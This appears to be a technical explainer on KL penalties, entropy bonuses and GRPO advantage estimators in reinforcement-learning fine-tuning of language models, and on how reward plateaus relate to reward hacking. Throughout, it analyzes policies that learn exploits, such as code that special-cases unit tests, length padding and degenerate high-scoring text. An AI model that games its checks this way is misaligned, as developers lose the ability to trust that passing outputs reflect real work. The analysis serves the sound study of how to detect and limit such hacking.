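# KL penalties and entropy bonuses after reward levels off in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

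## The training objective, its two regularizers and the reward plateau

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models helpful in conversation and, more recently, better at mathematics, programming and using software tools. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model trained hard against it can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good. Two optional terms in the training objective, known as regularizers, affect that risk. A KL penalty penalizes the model for diverging from an earlier version of itself, and an entropy bonus rewards randomness in what it writes. Their effect is harder to see when training continues after the average score has leveled off.

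### Policies, rewards and one step of training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output y gives the probability of the whole output given the prompt x, which Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes as π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. In the simplest setup, an episode is one prompt and one complete output, and the score comes once, at the end, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Agents that use tools may take dozens of turns before receiving a score.

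The proxy reward is the number the optimizer uses. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which they usually cannot compute and so cannot train on directly. An exploit, or reward hack, is an output that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task.

Proxy rewards can come from learned reward models, judge models or automatic verifiers. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on human choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs on pairs of summaries, so that the difference between two scores predicts which summary a labeler would prefer. The model was biased toward length. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, so a policy trained on the model's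 scores can gain from padding. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that grades an output using written instructions. Its particular weakness is that the text it grades is also part of its input. An automatic verifier is a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. It has no stylistic preferences to exploit, but it checks only what it was programmed to check, and code that special-cases the unit tests will pass them. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training against verifiers on a small budget, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

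One training iteration roughly follows the procedure that *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that operate everyday apps by writing code. The policy produces n outputs for each task in a batch, and the scorer grades them. The training code converts the grades into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output did than a baseline, and takes a gradient step. In that step, each advantage multiplies the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of its output, so outputs with positive advantage tend to become more likely at the expense of the rest. The updated policy then produces outputs for the next batch.

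Much current work takes its baseline from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

If one output in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the success has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. In a zero-variance group, where all eight outputs get the same reward because they are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient.

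GRPO also clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which limits how much one batch can move the policy. Clipping differs from a KL penalty because the "old" policy is the one that sampled the batch, and it changes as training proceeds, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. The policy can therefore still move far from its starting point over many small updates.

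### The objective and its symbols

With both regularizers present, training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α · H(π)

The first term is the average proxy reward, over prompts from the training set and outputs from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. The developers choose the coefficients β and α, and either may be zero. For a single prompt, the other two quantities are

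KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

where the sums run over all possible outputs, and training averages the results over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability where the reference had little. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same output and highest when all outputs are equally likely. With natural logarithms, both come out in units called nats.

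Suppose a coding prompt has only three possible outputs: a correct solution, a failed attempt, and an exploit that passes the tests without solving the problem. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exploit | 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
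| Average proxy reward | | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.97 | 2.14 |
| Entropy | | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the earlier checkpoint, the KL divergence is 0.60·ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.49) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.01), or 0.11 − 0.16 + 1.02 = 0.97 nats. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.23 + 0.36 = 0.90. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and α = 0.01, the objective is 0.90 − 0.039 + 0.009 = 0.870, against 0.517 for the reference policy. The checkpoint therefore scores much higher on the objective, although a third of its successes are now fake.

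Almost all of the divergence comes from the exploit, because the sum weights each output by its probability under the current policy. This direction is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead weights each output by its probability under the reference. It is 0.65 here, and the exploit contributes −0.03, since the reference almost never produced it. Entropy rose between the reference and the earlier checkpoint. An entropy bonus would have rewarded that first stage of the hack, because it rewards any more even spread of probability, whatever the outputs are.

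The two regularizers overlap. Expanding the logarithm gives

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

so a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β. What it adds is the second piece, which lowers the objective for outputs that were improbable under the reference. A separate entropy bonus has no such anchor.

Entropy bonuses are used because this kind of training tends to reduce entropy. One explanation, from Tomihari, is that when a model's internal representations of different contexts point in similar directions, part of each update raises the sampled token most, whatever the context. Because the model mostly samples tokens it already favored, rewarding them sharpens the distribution further.

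Implementations put the KL penalty and the entropy bonus in either the reward or the loss. The early systems subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation and gives it its own gradient. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) includes the entropy bonus in the reward to match the older treatment of KL.

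### How the KL term came into use

The KL penalty was used on music models before it was used on chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned to write melodies from data and trained it further with a reward based on rules of music theory, while a fixed copy of the original network supplied the reference probabilities. Hand-made rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, so the researchers wanted to correct the network without overwriting what it had learned from data. The entropy term was a by-product of the mathematics, and they welcomed it because it kept the melodies varied.

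Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The penalty was meant to preserve entropy and keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores were valid. In their story-continuation tasks it also had to keep the text coherent, since the labelers judged only style. When they removed the penalty and trained on a sentiment classifier's score, the policy answered unrelated story openings with the same gibberish, ending "easily easily easily!", at a mean score equivalent to 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced different gibberish at about the same score. This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty kept the text coherent by holding the policy close to the pretrained model, not by preserving entropy.

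The KL penalty kept the model's output close to ordinary text, but this did not ensure good behavior. A coding error once flipped the sign of the reward in their system, while the KL penalty continued to regularize toward natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit continuations of any opening, because the instructions had told labelers to rate those lowest.

The same team found that runs with identical β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. To make runs comparable they let β vary. They chose a target divergence and after each measurement computed

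e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 15, the relative error is 0.5. The adaptive controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. Doubling β takes about 35 such corrections in a row. If the policy keeps drifting, the penalty per nat keeps rising, whereas a constant β would leave it unchanged.

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term as an entropy bonus and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. They also trained policies at a range of β and had people compare the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization raised the predicted preference while actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings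 both without the penalty (β = 0) and when it was too strong (β = 2), with the best values around 0.01 to 0.02. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the term.

### What a flat reward curve can mean

A reward plateau is a stretch of training in which average proxy reward no longer rises noticeably. Runs in very different states can show the same plateau.

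When reward levels off, the policy may have mastered its prompts, so that every sample succeeds, or the prompts may be too hard, so that every sample fails. Either way, nearly all groups have zero reward variance and provide no reward gradient. Even if a policy solves a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight samples contain no success, and Pu and colleagues show that the signal fades symmetrically as a task approaches mastery. Both conditions can also occur together. An average reward of 0.6 may mean that the policy always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the other 40%, in which case no prompt provides a reward gradient.

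In other plateaus, the groups still contain a mix of rewards, so the reward term still produces a gradient, but the KL penalty's gradient cancels it. At the current β, the penalty for additional divergence would outweigh any further gain in reward. Lowering β should therefore let the reward rise again, which it would not do in the previous kind of plateau.

Reward can also appear to level off because progress is slow. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their sentiment experiment, where they knew the reward function and could use sampling to estimate the best reward attainable at a given KL divergence. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, the policies were still well short of that reward. Further training closed most of the gap, so the objective was not what had limited reward at that point.

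Even a correct diagnosis of the average reward doesn't show whether the policy is still changing. Between the two checkpoints in the table, average proxy reward stays at 0.90 while the sound solution and the exploit swap probabilities, which halves the share of genuine solutions. Entropy stays the same because the three probabilities are the same in a different order. Only the KL divergence changes, and in practice such a change is ambiguous. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which divergence from the reference rises and then wanders while reward climbs, and he considers it healthy. Policies do keep changing late in training. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on controlling entropy, reports that the entropy of a plain GRPO run dropped quickly at first and then kept declining to a very low level.

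In the example, a KL penalty with β = 0.04 lowers the later checkpoint's objective by 0.047 relative to the earlier one's. The reward and entropy bonus are the same for both, so the penalty slightly favors the sound solution. If the exploit earned 1.16 instead of 1, the later checkpoint would have the higher objective. Whether the regularizers pull a policy back from exploits during a plateau or leave room for exploits to grow depends on comparisons like this one and on how quickly an actual optimizer responds to such small differences.

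## What still drives updates once the reward curve is flat

Average reward can stay flat while the updates behind it remain large. With both regularizers in the loss, each prompt contributes the gradient

g = (1/n) Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i|x) − β ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α ∇H(π)

and the training code averages these over the batch. At a plateau, the balance between the reward term and the KL term differs greatly from prompt to prompt, depending on how the rewards within each group are spread.

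### Groups in which every output earns the same reward

A lemma in *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows why zero-variance groups give no reward gradient. When every reward equals the group mean, each advantage is 0/0, which GRPO implementations set to zero by convention or by adding a small constant to the denominator. For each output, the clipped objective multiplies the advantage by both the probability ratio and the clipped ratio, then takes the smaller product. Both products are zero whatever the ratio is, so the reward part of the objective is zero for every setting of the model's parameters. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and only the regularizers can contribute to the update from these groups.

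A KL penalty has its best chance of undoing an exploit when every sample in a group earns the same reward. Suppose the policy now always passes the tests for the coding prompt in the earlier table, mostly by exploiting them. All eight samples earn 1, so the reward term does not reinforce the exploit, while the penalty lowers the probability of the outputs that have risen furthest above their reference probability. If sound solutions come back as a result, they also earn 1, so the group still has zero variance and the penalty remains unopposed. The reward term affects the update again only when a sample fails the tests, and it then raises the probability of exploits and sound solutions alike.

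All of this requires β to be above zero. Hu and colleagues set both β and the entropy coefficient to zero in their runs, so a zero-variance group contributed nothing to the updates in their GRPO baseline. The policy's behavior on such a prompt can still change, because updates from other prompts change the shared parameters.

Zero-variance groups are common. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no correct output for more than 35% of prompts in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training recipe, reports that the number of prompts with only correct outputs keeps rising during training. The regularizers therefore tend to act alone on a growing share of the batch as reward levels off.

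The lemma assumes that the KL penalty sits in the loss. If the code instead subtracts it from the reward before normalization, an all-correct group no longer has equal rewards. Write k_i for log[π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)]. Each output then earns 1 − βk_i, and its advantage is

A_i = −(k_i − mean(k)) / std(k)

in which β has canceled out. On these prompts any positive β, however small, produces a full-size push toward the reference. Hu and colleagues add a bonus of their own, for novel solutions, after normalization rather than before it, to avoid this kind of entanglement.

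### Small gaps become full-size advantages

When rewards are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation can still produce large advantages. Suppose one of 16 outputs scores 1.00 and the other fifteen score 0.99. The mean is 0.990625 and the standard deviation is about 0.00242, so the best output gets an advantage of 0.009375/0.00242, or about +3.87, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If the fifteen had scored 0, the advantages would be the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two, the better output gets +1 and the worse one −1, no matter how close their rewards are.

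An exploit that adds a hundredth of a point to the reward therefore counts as much as the difference between solving a problem and failing it. This matters most with reward models and judges, which give graded scores. Once every output scores well, the remaining differences may well come from a quirk of the scorer, such as the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

Sampling and smoothing both limit the amplification. An update can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it, and an exploit with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes a smoothed version of GRPO that divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the value in the paper's plots, the best output's advantage falls from 3.87 to 2.35 for a reward gap of 0.01, and to 0.30 for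 a gap of 0.001.

If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, the rewards of two outputs can't differ by 0.01, but an exploit can still get a higher average reward by passing slightly more often. If honest attempts pass 95% of the time and the exploit always passes, the exploit's average reward is 0.05 higher. While nearly all attempts are honest, the standard deviation of the reward (σ) is about 0.22, so in large groups the exploit's average advantage is about 0.23 higher.

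### The penalty in units of reward

Dividing by σ also changes what a given β means. Taking 1/σ out of the gradient (and leaving the entropy bonus aside) gives

g = (1/σ) · [(1/n) Σ (r_i − mean(r)) ∇log π(y_i|x) − βσ ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Inside the brackets, the rewards are in their original units and the KL term has coefficient βσ. The effective penalty therefore shrinks as the policy concentrates on outputs with similar rewards, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. An entropy bonus in the loss shrinks in the same way, because its coefficient becomes ασ. The table shows the effect for β = 0.04 and groups of 16.

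| Rewards in the group | σ | Effective coefficient βσ | Divergence offset by a gain of 0.01 in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight score 1, eight score 0 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.5 nats |
| Fifteen score 1, one scores 0 | 0.242 | 0.0097 | 1.0 nats |
| One scores 1.00, fifteen score 0.99 | 0.00242 | 0.000097 | 103 nats |
| No division by σ | any | 0.040 | 0.25 nats |

In the coding example, the later checkpoint had a higher exploit probability and would have the better objective only if the reward for the exploit was at least 1.16. That calculation used raw rewards. Dividing them by a σ of about 0.3 would lower the threshold to about 1.05.

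As the rewards in a group get closer together, the KL term becomes negligible relative to the reward term, but when the rewards are exactly equal, the KL term is the only one left. Graded rewards can be arbitrarily close without being equal. With 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, however, the standard deviation σ is either zero or at least 0.33, so the effective KL coefficient stays above about a third of β in any group that still has a reward signal.

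Mroueh works out where repeated rounds of this lead, assuming 0-or-1 rewards, no clipping and a policy that fully optimizes the penalized objective in each round. If p is the probability of earning a reward of 1 under the policy that sampled the batch, the next policy satisfies

log-odds(p_next) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))

The second term is the reciprocal of the effective coefficient. It is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. Mroueh proves that any fixed point of this recursion, a value of p that the recursion leaves unchanged, lies above p_ref. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.2, the recursion settles at about 0.68. But if updates from other prompts have already raised p above roughly 0.935, the penalty weakens enough for p to rise to 1. At β = 0.04 the second term is never below about 50, which is enough to bring p close to 1 for almost any prompt in a single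 round. "Success" here means earning the reward, so it includes exploits.

Real training changes the model much less than the recursion predicts. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1. At that setting, the recursion predicts near-certain success on any question the reference model sometimes solves, but average success on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The theory is therefore more useful for showing how weakly the penalty opposes a reward difference than for predicting where a run will stop.

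Some estimators don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which uses r_i − mean(r) as the advantage. This reduces the best output's advantage in the near-tied group from 3.87 to 0.0094. Vojnovic and Yun show that it also restores the ordinary expected reward, multiplied by 1 − 1/n, so the effective coefficient is β · n/(n − 1), or 1.07β for groups of 16. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each output with the mean of the others. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO times n/(n − 1). The two factors cancel, so the effective coefficient is exactly β.

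The choice of estimator also affects how long the reward keeps driving updates on nearly solved prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Verma, 2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in success probability p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), while Dr. GRPO weights every improvement by 1. GRPO's weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. Verma considers this a bias, since prompts that the policy solves half the time carry the most information. Under Dr. GRPO, the reward's effect therefore fades sooner as p approaches 1, and a KL penalty with the same β has more influence there. Dr. GRPO offers no extra protection against an exploit that earns substantially more reward.

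### When training code skips tied groups

In some training setups, the KL penalty never applies to zero-variance groups, where a prompt's outputs are all correct or all incorrect, because these groups are discarded before the update. *DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling, to keep such groups from shrinking the effective batch. The policy answers more prompts than the batch needs, and the code discards the zero-variance groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

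DAPO's objective, which *Writing-Zero* (2025) prints in full, has no KL term, so the filter removes no penalty there. But developers can add a penalty to a recipe with dynamic sampling, and other code may skip zero-variance groups when computing the loss. In both cases, a discarded prompt gets no KL gradient, even if the configuration file lists β = 0.04. If the policy exploits the tests in all eight samples for a prompt, that prompt drops out of training, although no reward gradient would have opposed the penalty there.

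For a prompt with success probability p, a filter that drops groups with identical rewards keeps a group of n outputs with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With groups of eight, that is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.95 and 8% at p = 0.99. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on prompts of middling difficulty. Filtering also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, by a factor of about 13 at p = 0.99. At that success rate, an unfiltered run applies the penalty to every group but gets a reward signal from only 8% of them, while a filtered run uses only that 8% for both. A filter that removes only exact ties also keeps the near-ties that graded rewards produce, where the penalty is weakest.

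In experiments by Hu and colleagues, DAPO had to generate an average of 3.05 batches to fill one, so its filter may have discarded up to two-thirds of the groups. To save that computation, *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict each prompt's success rate and generates outputs only when the prediction is between 0.2 and 0.8. This excludes some prompts that would have produced mixed rewards, so a KL penalty would not act on those either.

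Other methods keep the tied groups and give them a new signal. Zhang and colleagues replace the observed success rate with a Bayesian estimate, (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes among n outputs. Eight successes out of eight give 0.9, so every output beats the baseline and training reinforces all of them. If all eight are exploits, this adds a push toward the exploit on a prompt where the KL penalty would otherwise act alone. The novelty bonus in *ExTra* carries a similar risk because it rewards outputs that the verifier accepts and that differ from earlier accepted ones, and a new exploit can meet both conditions.

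### A spring model of the plateau

On prompts that still produce mixed rewards, a plateau can be a balance between reward and penalty. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, model how training approaches that balance. They write e for the difference between the current expected reward and its fixed point, and derive

M·e″ + C·e′ + K·e = noise

This is the equation of a weight on a damped spring under random kicks. The optimizer's momentum supplies the inertia M, and sampling from an outdated policy reduces the damping C. The kicks come from estimating the gradient with a finite group, so larger groups make them weaker. The stiffness K is proportional to β(1 − h′), where h′ is the slope of Mroueh's recursion at the fixed point. With a smaller β, reward takes longer to settle and fluctuates more widely around its plateau.

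The derivation makes the mean-field assumption that expected reward alone summarizes the policy well enough to predict how training proceeds. This holds exactly for a simple policy over a fixed list of outputs, but only approximately for a neural network. The assumption also rules out the case of most concern here, in which the policy changes while average reward stays the same. The two checkpoints in the coding example have the same average reward, so they count as the same state under this assumption, even though the exploit is twice as likely in the later one.

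Ghosh and colleagues fitted the resulting curve to training reward on grade-school math for three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with R² of at least 0.91. The fit is good, but it does not test whether stiffness grows with β, because the curve has three free parameters and all the runs used β = 0.005.

Their diagnostics are more useful for interpreting a flat curve. They logged the fraction of prompts whose outputs all earned the same reward. The policy may have reached a fixed point if that fraction stays low, but the reward signal is disappearing if it climbs. The fraction climbed most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the largest of the three models, which also moved furthest from its reference.

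### Drift from errors in token weights

A policy can also drift because the training code weights tokens incorrectly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified such a bias in the original GRPO loss, which averages over the tokens in each output. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 100-token wrong answer. Wrong answers may then grow longer, even if average reward does not change.

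Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, study a less visible source of error in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training systems usually generate outputs with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Let ρ be the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's, and X a token's contribution to the intended objective. The optimizer then in effect maximizes

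J′ ≈ J + Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

The extra term unintentionally rewards a correlation between a token's contribution and the mismatch. Dong and colleagues call optimizing for this correlation "objective-level hacking". Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the verifier is flawless.

They tested the idea on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. Correcting the objective for the mismatch slowed the mismatch's growth. Then, in a stable setup, they multiplied the weight of low-probability tokens by 1.2, 2 or 3. Even the smallest change made the mismatch grow, and larger ones made it grow faster, with lasting damage to performance. Random weights that averaged 1 did not do this, which suggests that the effect requires a consistent bias. The mismatch also distorts the token weights further, creating a feedback loop. In a dense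 model, which uses the whole network for every token, the mismatch rose by about 2%, compared with 88% in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of steps.

X contains the advantage, so groups with identical rewards add nothing to this drift. The drift comes from prompts that still have mixed rewards, and dynamic sampling fills the batch with these prompts. Dong and colleagues left the KL term out of their objective, so their experiments do not show whether a KL penalty would have slowed the drift.

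## Where a KL penalty settles and how much exploitation it allows

The penalized objective has a definite maximum, regardless of how the policy drifts during a plateau. A short formula gives its location and, if we ignore the entropy bonus, needs only the rewards, the reference policy and β. Exploiting the reward more improves the objective until the policy reaches that maximum, after which the added penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

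### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by computing how far an arbitrary policy π is from π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − E[r]/β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

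Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, log Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which they consider a flaw even when the reward is perfect. With a penalty, each extra point of reward adds 1/β nats of evidence for an output, whether the point comes from an honest answer or an exploit.

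### How likely the exploit is at the optimum

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit with probability p0, and the exploit earns Δ more than every other output. Adding up the formula over the other outputs leaves a single equation for p*, the exploit's probability at the optimum:

log-odds(p*) = log-odds(p0) + Δ/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for any pair of outputs. The probability p* is the residual slack, the amount of exploitation that the penalized objective allows at its optimum. For p0 = one in a million and Δ = 0.1, p* depends on β as follows:

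| β | Δ/β | Residual slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.0012% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.0072 | 13.8 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 20 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 100 | practically 100% |

At β = 0.02, the exploit is about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy but still very rare. At β = 0.005, the optimal policy does almost nothing else. The even point, where the exploit takes half the probability, is at

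β = Δ / ln(1/p0)

which is about 0.0072 here. The transition is abrupt: lowering β from 0.0108 to 0.0054 takes the slack from 1% to 99%.

The even point is proportional to the reward gap Δ but depends only logarithmically on how rare the exploit is. Making the exploit a million times rarer, at one in a trillion samples, only halves the even point to 0.0036, while raising Δ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by ten. The gap can easily be 1 on a prompt the model cannot solve, where every honest attempt scores 0 and the exploit scores 1. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy then assigns the exploit more than 99.99% of the probability, although the reference model produced it once in a million samples.

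Exploitation can rise substantially without a visible change in the reward curve. At β = 0.01, moving from the reference to the optimum makes the exploit more than 20,000 times as likely, but average reward rises by only 0.002. A run may end long before the policy reaches that optimum. In GRPO, the effective coefficient βσ is smaller than β, so the penalty allows more exploitation than the configured value suggests.

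The same β also allows different amounts of exploitation on different prompts. With Δ = 0.1, holding the slack to 0.1% requires a β of at least 0.0145 if the reference produces the exploit once in a million samples, and 0.043 if it does so once in ten thousand. Dymetman makes a similar point about success rates. For the optimal policy to pass a verifier 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it. That would make β easier to interpret, but exploits would also count as passes.

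### Exploits that tie with honest answers

When an exploit and an honest answer both pass a 0-or-1 verifier, they earn the same reward, so the optimal policy weights their reference probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β). The ratio between their probabilities therefore stays the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

In the earlier coding example, the reference produces the sound solution with probability 0.50 and the exploit with probability 0.01. At the optimum for β = 0.04, nearly every output passes, and 2% of outputs are exploits. The checkpoints' exploit probabilities, 0.30 and 0.60, are far above that, so on this prompt the penalty pushes the policy toward the sound solution. For the exploit and the sound solution to be equally likely at the optimum, the exploit would have to earn β·ln(0.50/0.01), or 0.156, more reward. If the sound solution earns 1, the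 exploit would have to earn about 1.16, which is the threshold at which the later checkpoint overtook the earlier one.

However, the reference policy may have made the exploit more likely than an honest solution. In the next example, the exploit is equally likely on two tasks, but honest solutions are a thousand times less likely on the hard one.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions under the reference | 1% | 0.001% |
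| Exploits under the reference | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Pass rate at the optimum, β = 0.2 | 60% | 1.6% |
| Pass rate at the optimum, β = 0.04 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Exploits among passing outputs, any β | 1% | 91% |

Raising β from 0.04 to 0.2 makes the policy fail more often, but the ratio of honest to fake passes stays the same. The penalty pulls the policy back toward answers that were likely under the reference, and on hard tasks the exploit can be one of them. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore answers that the reference policy rarely gives, describes the same effect on honest solutions. Even when a rare correct answer is rewarded, its low probability under the reference still limits how often the trained policy gives it.

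Penalizing departures from the reference can even undo progress. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze a prompt with one correct and one incorrect response, both of which the verifier accepts. Their penalty applies when the ratio of the two responses' probabilities departs from the ratio under the reference. If training on other prompts has made the policy favor the correct response more than the reference did, the penalty shifts probability from the correct response to the incorrect one. Their penalty is simpler than a KL term, but a KL term settles at the same ratio in this case.

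Actual training does not reliably preserve the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference model favored. The formula could account for those runs if that preference was strong enough. It cannot account for the runs that settled on 2, because the optimum never reverses the reference model's preference when rewards are equal.

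Feedback from sampling could explain the discrepancy. The policy samples a likelier answer more often, so training reinforces it more often. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), the researchers study this feedback in a simple policy that has one adjustable score per outcome. For an exploit and a sound solution that both earn 1, while failures earn 0, their equation becomes

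d/dt log(p_exploit / p_sound) = (1 − p) · (p_exploit − p_sound)

where p is the overall pass rate. Whichever is ahead pulls further ahead. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty merely opposes it. In the case of a tie, though, the factor 1 − p shrinks as failures disappear, so the drift becomes very slow once nearly every output passes. Moya and colleagues derive the same equation and caution that it comes from this particular parameterization, so neural policies need not follow it. At the earlier checkpoint it favors the sound solution, and at the later one the exploit. A temporary lead for the exploit can therefore matter even when its reward is no higher.

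### Binary rewards and the filtered model

Ties also explain why a small KL penalty differs from none. When rewards are 0 or 1, every policy that always passes gets the maximum average reward. One policy repeats a single passing answer, another spreads its probability over thousands, and a third uses only exploits. Dymetman notes that the reward alone gives no reason to choose among these policies.

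Any positive β breaks the tie in favor of the policy closest to the reference. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all failing outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Sampling from the reference until an output passes gives the same distribution. In theory, even a tiny penalty keeps exploits at their original share of passing outputs, which is 1% on the easy task above and 91% on the hard one. When β is zero, the objective doesn't determine that share, so it depends on the optimizer's path.

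This result assumes that the policy can represent the filtered model, which requires it to coordinate its choices across a whole output. Dymetman gives an example where this assumption fails, using three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences pass. But the policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. It can pass reliably by repeating one token, but it cannot reproduce the full range of valid sequences.

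At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one of them. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences that the policy now rarely produces. The same restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by failing more often, and at small β the objective penalizes failures far more than distance from the reference. A policy that can represent the filtered model also collapses at small β when gradient ascent starts from the reference, so the limited policy class is not the only cause of the collapse.

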